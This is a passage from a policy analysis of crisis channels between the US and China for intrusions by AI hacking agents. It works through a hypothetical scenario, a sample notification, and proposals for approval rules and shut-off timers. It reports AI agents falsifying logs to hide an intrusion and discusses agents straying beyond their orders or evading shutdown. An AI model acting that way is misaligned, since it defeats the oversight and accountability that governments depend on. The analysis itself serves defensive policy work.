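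A crisis channel also needs people to answer it. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and several Chinese technology agencies supported the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent's Treasury now leads the American side. Treasury officials can pass on a message, but they can't tell whether an internet address belongs to Cyber Command. Triolo therefore expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and Godek and Elmgren would add people from industry and from both military and civilian cyber agencies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

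The staff also need a deadline. In the second version of the crisis between Norland and Surland, AI agents entered Norland's satellite station at hour 3, and Norland's leaders met at hour 11 to decide what to do. Suppose instead that the agents belong to a Surland company and nobody in the government sent them. The company takes three hours to notice and two more to tell the government. Officials then spend six hours asking every agency whether it was involved, and an hour sending the message to Norland. The message arrives at hour 15, four hours after Norland's leaders met.

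If Surland sends the technical facts before it finishes asking its agencies, the message arrives at hour 9. That is a reason to send two messages, an early one about what happened and a later one about who was responsible. Surland would also avoid issuing a denial before it knows whether the denial is true.

### A sample notification

Here is what Surland might send if the company's agent had entered a Norland power company instead, and how much of it Norland's engineers could check.

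| What Surland says | Can Norland check it? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent run by a Surland company entered your power company's network at 02:10 today. | Mostly. The network's logs should show the entry, but not who ran the agent. |
| It used these four internet addresses and this stolen staff account. | Yes, and engineers can search other networks for the same addresses. |
| It copied 312 files and changed nothing. | Partly, if the logs are complete and nobody has altered them. |
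| The company shut the agent down at 05:40. | Partly. Activity from those addresses should stop, but another copy could be running elsewhere. |
| No Surland agency ordered the intrusion or knew about it. | No. |
| The company has deleted the files. | No. |
| We will keep the agent's instructions and records for your experts to inspect. | Only later, and only if Surland lets them. |

Norland can check the technical claims most easily, but it has no way to check the claim about orders, which matters most. Even the technical claims may be unreliable, because logs can be falsified. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

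Still, the list of addresses and the stolen account let Norland's engineers remove the agent, whatever Surland intended. This answers part of LaRoche's question. Surland can't show that it never meant to attack, but it can help make an attack by this route impossible. A state that planned to cut the power would be reluctant to give up the route unless it had several others. Norland would have to allow for that possibility, because AI agents can find new routes easily.

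Companies could make their agents' records more convincing by depositing hashes of them every hour with somebody both countries trust. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Surland could then prove that it hadn't rewritten the records after the intrusion came to light. It couldn't prove that they were complete, or that no official had given an instruction by telephone. Finding such a depositary would also be difficult.

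Surland has secrets to protect as well. It names an account in the notice but doesn't explain how the agent obtained it, because the explanation might reveal a software flaw that Surland's own spies use. If Surland leaves the flaw out, Norland remains exposed to the next agent. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice that leaked to the press could embarrass the government that sent it and discourage it from sending another.

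The routine exchanges could be nearly as useful as the emergency messages. Officials who have discussed a dozen minor accidents will know what an ordinary notice looks like and which records the other side usually keeps. Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two sides review incidents together afterwards. If Norland's investigators found that the first notice had been accurate, they would have more reason to believe the next one.

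### Limits on where agents go and who sends them

Governments can also agree to keep their hackers away from certain targets or to control them more tightly, so that fewer intrusions need explaining.

UN member states already have a voluntary rule against damaging critical infrastructure. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, proposed that a state should not conduct hacking that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The rule covers damage rather than access, so a group like Volt Typhoon could spend five years inside a water company's network without violating the rule.

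A stricter rule would ban all intrusions into the industrial controls of power and water systems but would not cover spying on the same companies' office computers. Any intruder found in the controls would then be violating the agreement, and the targeted government wouldn't have to guess the intruder's purpose. States would have a strong incentive to cheat, because a state that expects a war wants this access beforehand, and one that keeps the rule while its rival doesn't could be at a disadvantage when fighting starts. Defenders can confirm the violations they find, but they can't verify that there are no others. AI agents can also stray from the office computers into the controls, so any violator could claim that its agent had done this without orders. The agreement would therefore have to hold governments responsible for where their agents go, whether or not they ordered it.

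Keeping hacking agents out of a rival's nuclear command systems would prevent the most dangerous misunderstandings. The Lima statement covers who decides to launch a country's own nuclear weapons, but not intrusions into another country's networks. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that China and the United States should look for red lines both can accept. A promise not to send hacking agents into each other's nuclear command systems would be such a line, and both countries could still use AI in their own.

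If two states pledged to keep out of each other's nuclear systems, each would benefit from a rival that wasn't afraid of losing its missiles, but would give up a way to learn whether the rival was about to launch them, just when it most wanted to know. The pledge would be harder to keep where conventional and nuclear forces use the same satellite station. Governments would have to say which systems were off limits, and a rival could use a precise list to choose targets. They could instead name categories, such as early-warning satellites, and accept some mistakes.

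Defenders could enforce such a pledge only by catching violators. If they detect each intrusion with a 30 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance of catching a rival at least once in four attempts is:

*1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76 per cent*

That might deter a casual violation, but it is less likely to stop a government that believes war is close. The victim would still have to show that the intruder wasn't from a third country.

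A government benefits from requiring senior officials to approve risky operations even if its rival doesn't do the same, so this rule depends less on the rival's good faith. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the June directive requires AI systems used in national security to be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, goes further and would involve a human in any military decision that AI makes, but it may not apply when a civilian intelligence agency breaks into a power company's network. A person could also approve an AI agent's mission and not know a few days later which networks it had entered.

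An approval rule would help most if governments kept a central record of where their agents were operating. Surland's leaders could then look up the satellite station when Norland called, instead of denying an intrusion by their own hackers. Governments are tempted to let junior officers approve more operations when speed seems vital. A rival can't see whether this has happened, only whether the answers it gets over the crisis line turn out to be right.

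Shut-off mechanisms would let a government stop its agent after a call from another state. The simplest is an order to stop, which fails if the agent has lost contact with its operators. A timer is safer because it stops the agent unless the operators renew it, for example every six hours. An agent that loses contact would then run for at most six more hours, and three on average. The agent that Kaspersky timed took less than an hour to reach a database and copy it, so six hours may be too long near a power grid.

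Operators have good reasons to dislike timers that stop an agent unless they regularly renew it. Renewals create traffic that defenders may notice, and defenders can easily stop the agent by cutting its connection. A military that relied on agents in wartime would be tempted to remove the timer just when an accident would be most dangerous. A rival could test a shut-off only by asking for a pause and watching whether the number of intrusions fell, and it would miss any agents that were well hidden or had been instructed to stay inactive.

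It also matters who has the authority to stop a model. A clause in the American directive appears meant to prevent AI companies from interrupting or changing their models during national security missions on their own initiative, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis cited by Fudan University. This protects commanders from a supplier switching off an agent in the middle of an operation. But a company that saw its model heading into a rival's early-warning network might first have to find an official with the authority to stop it.
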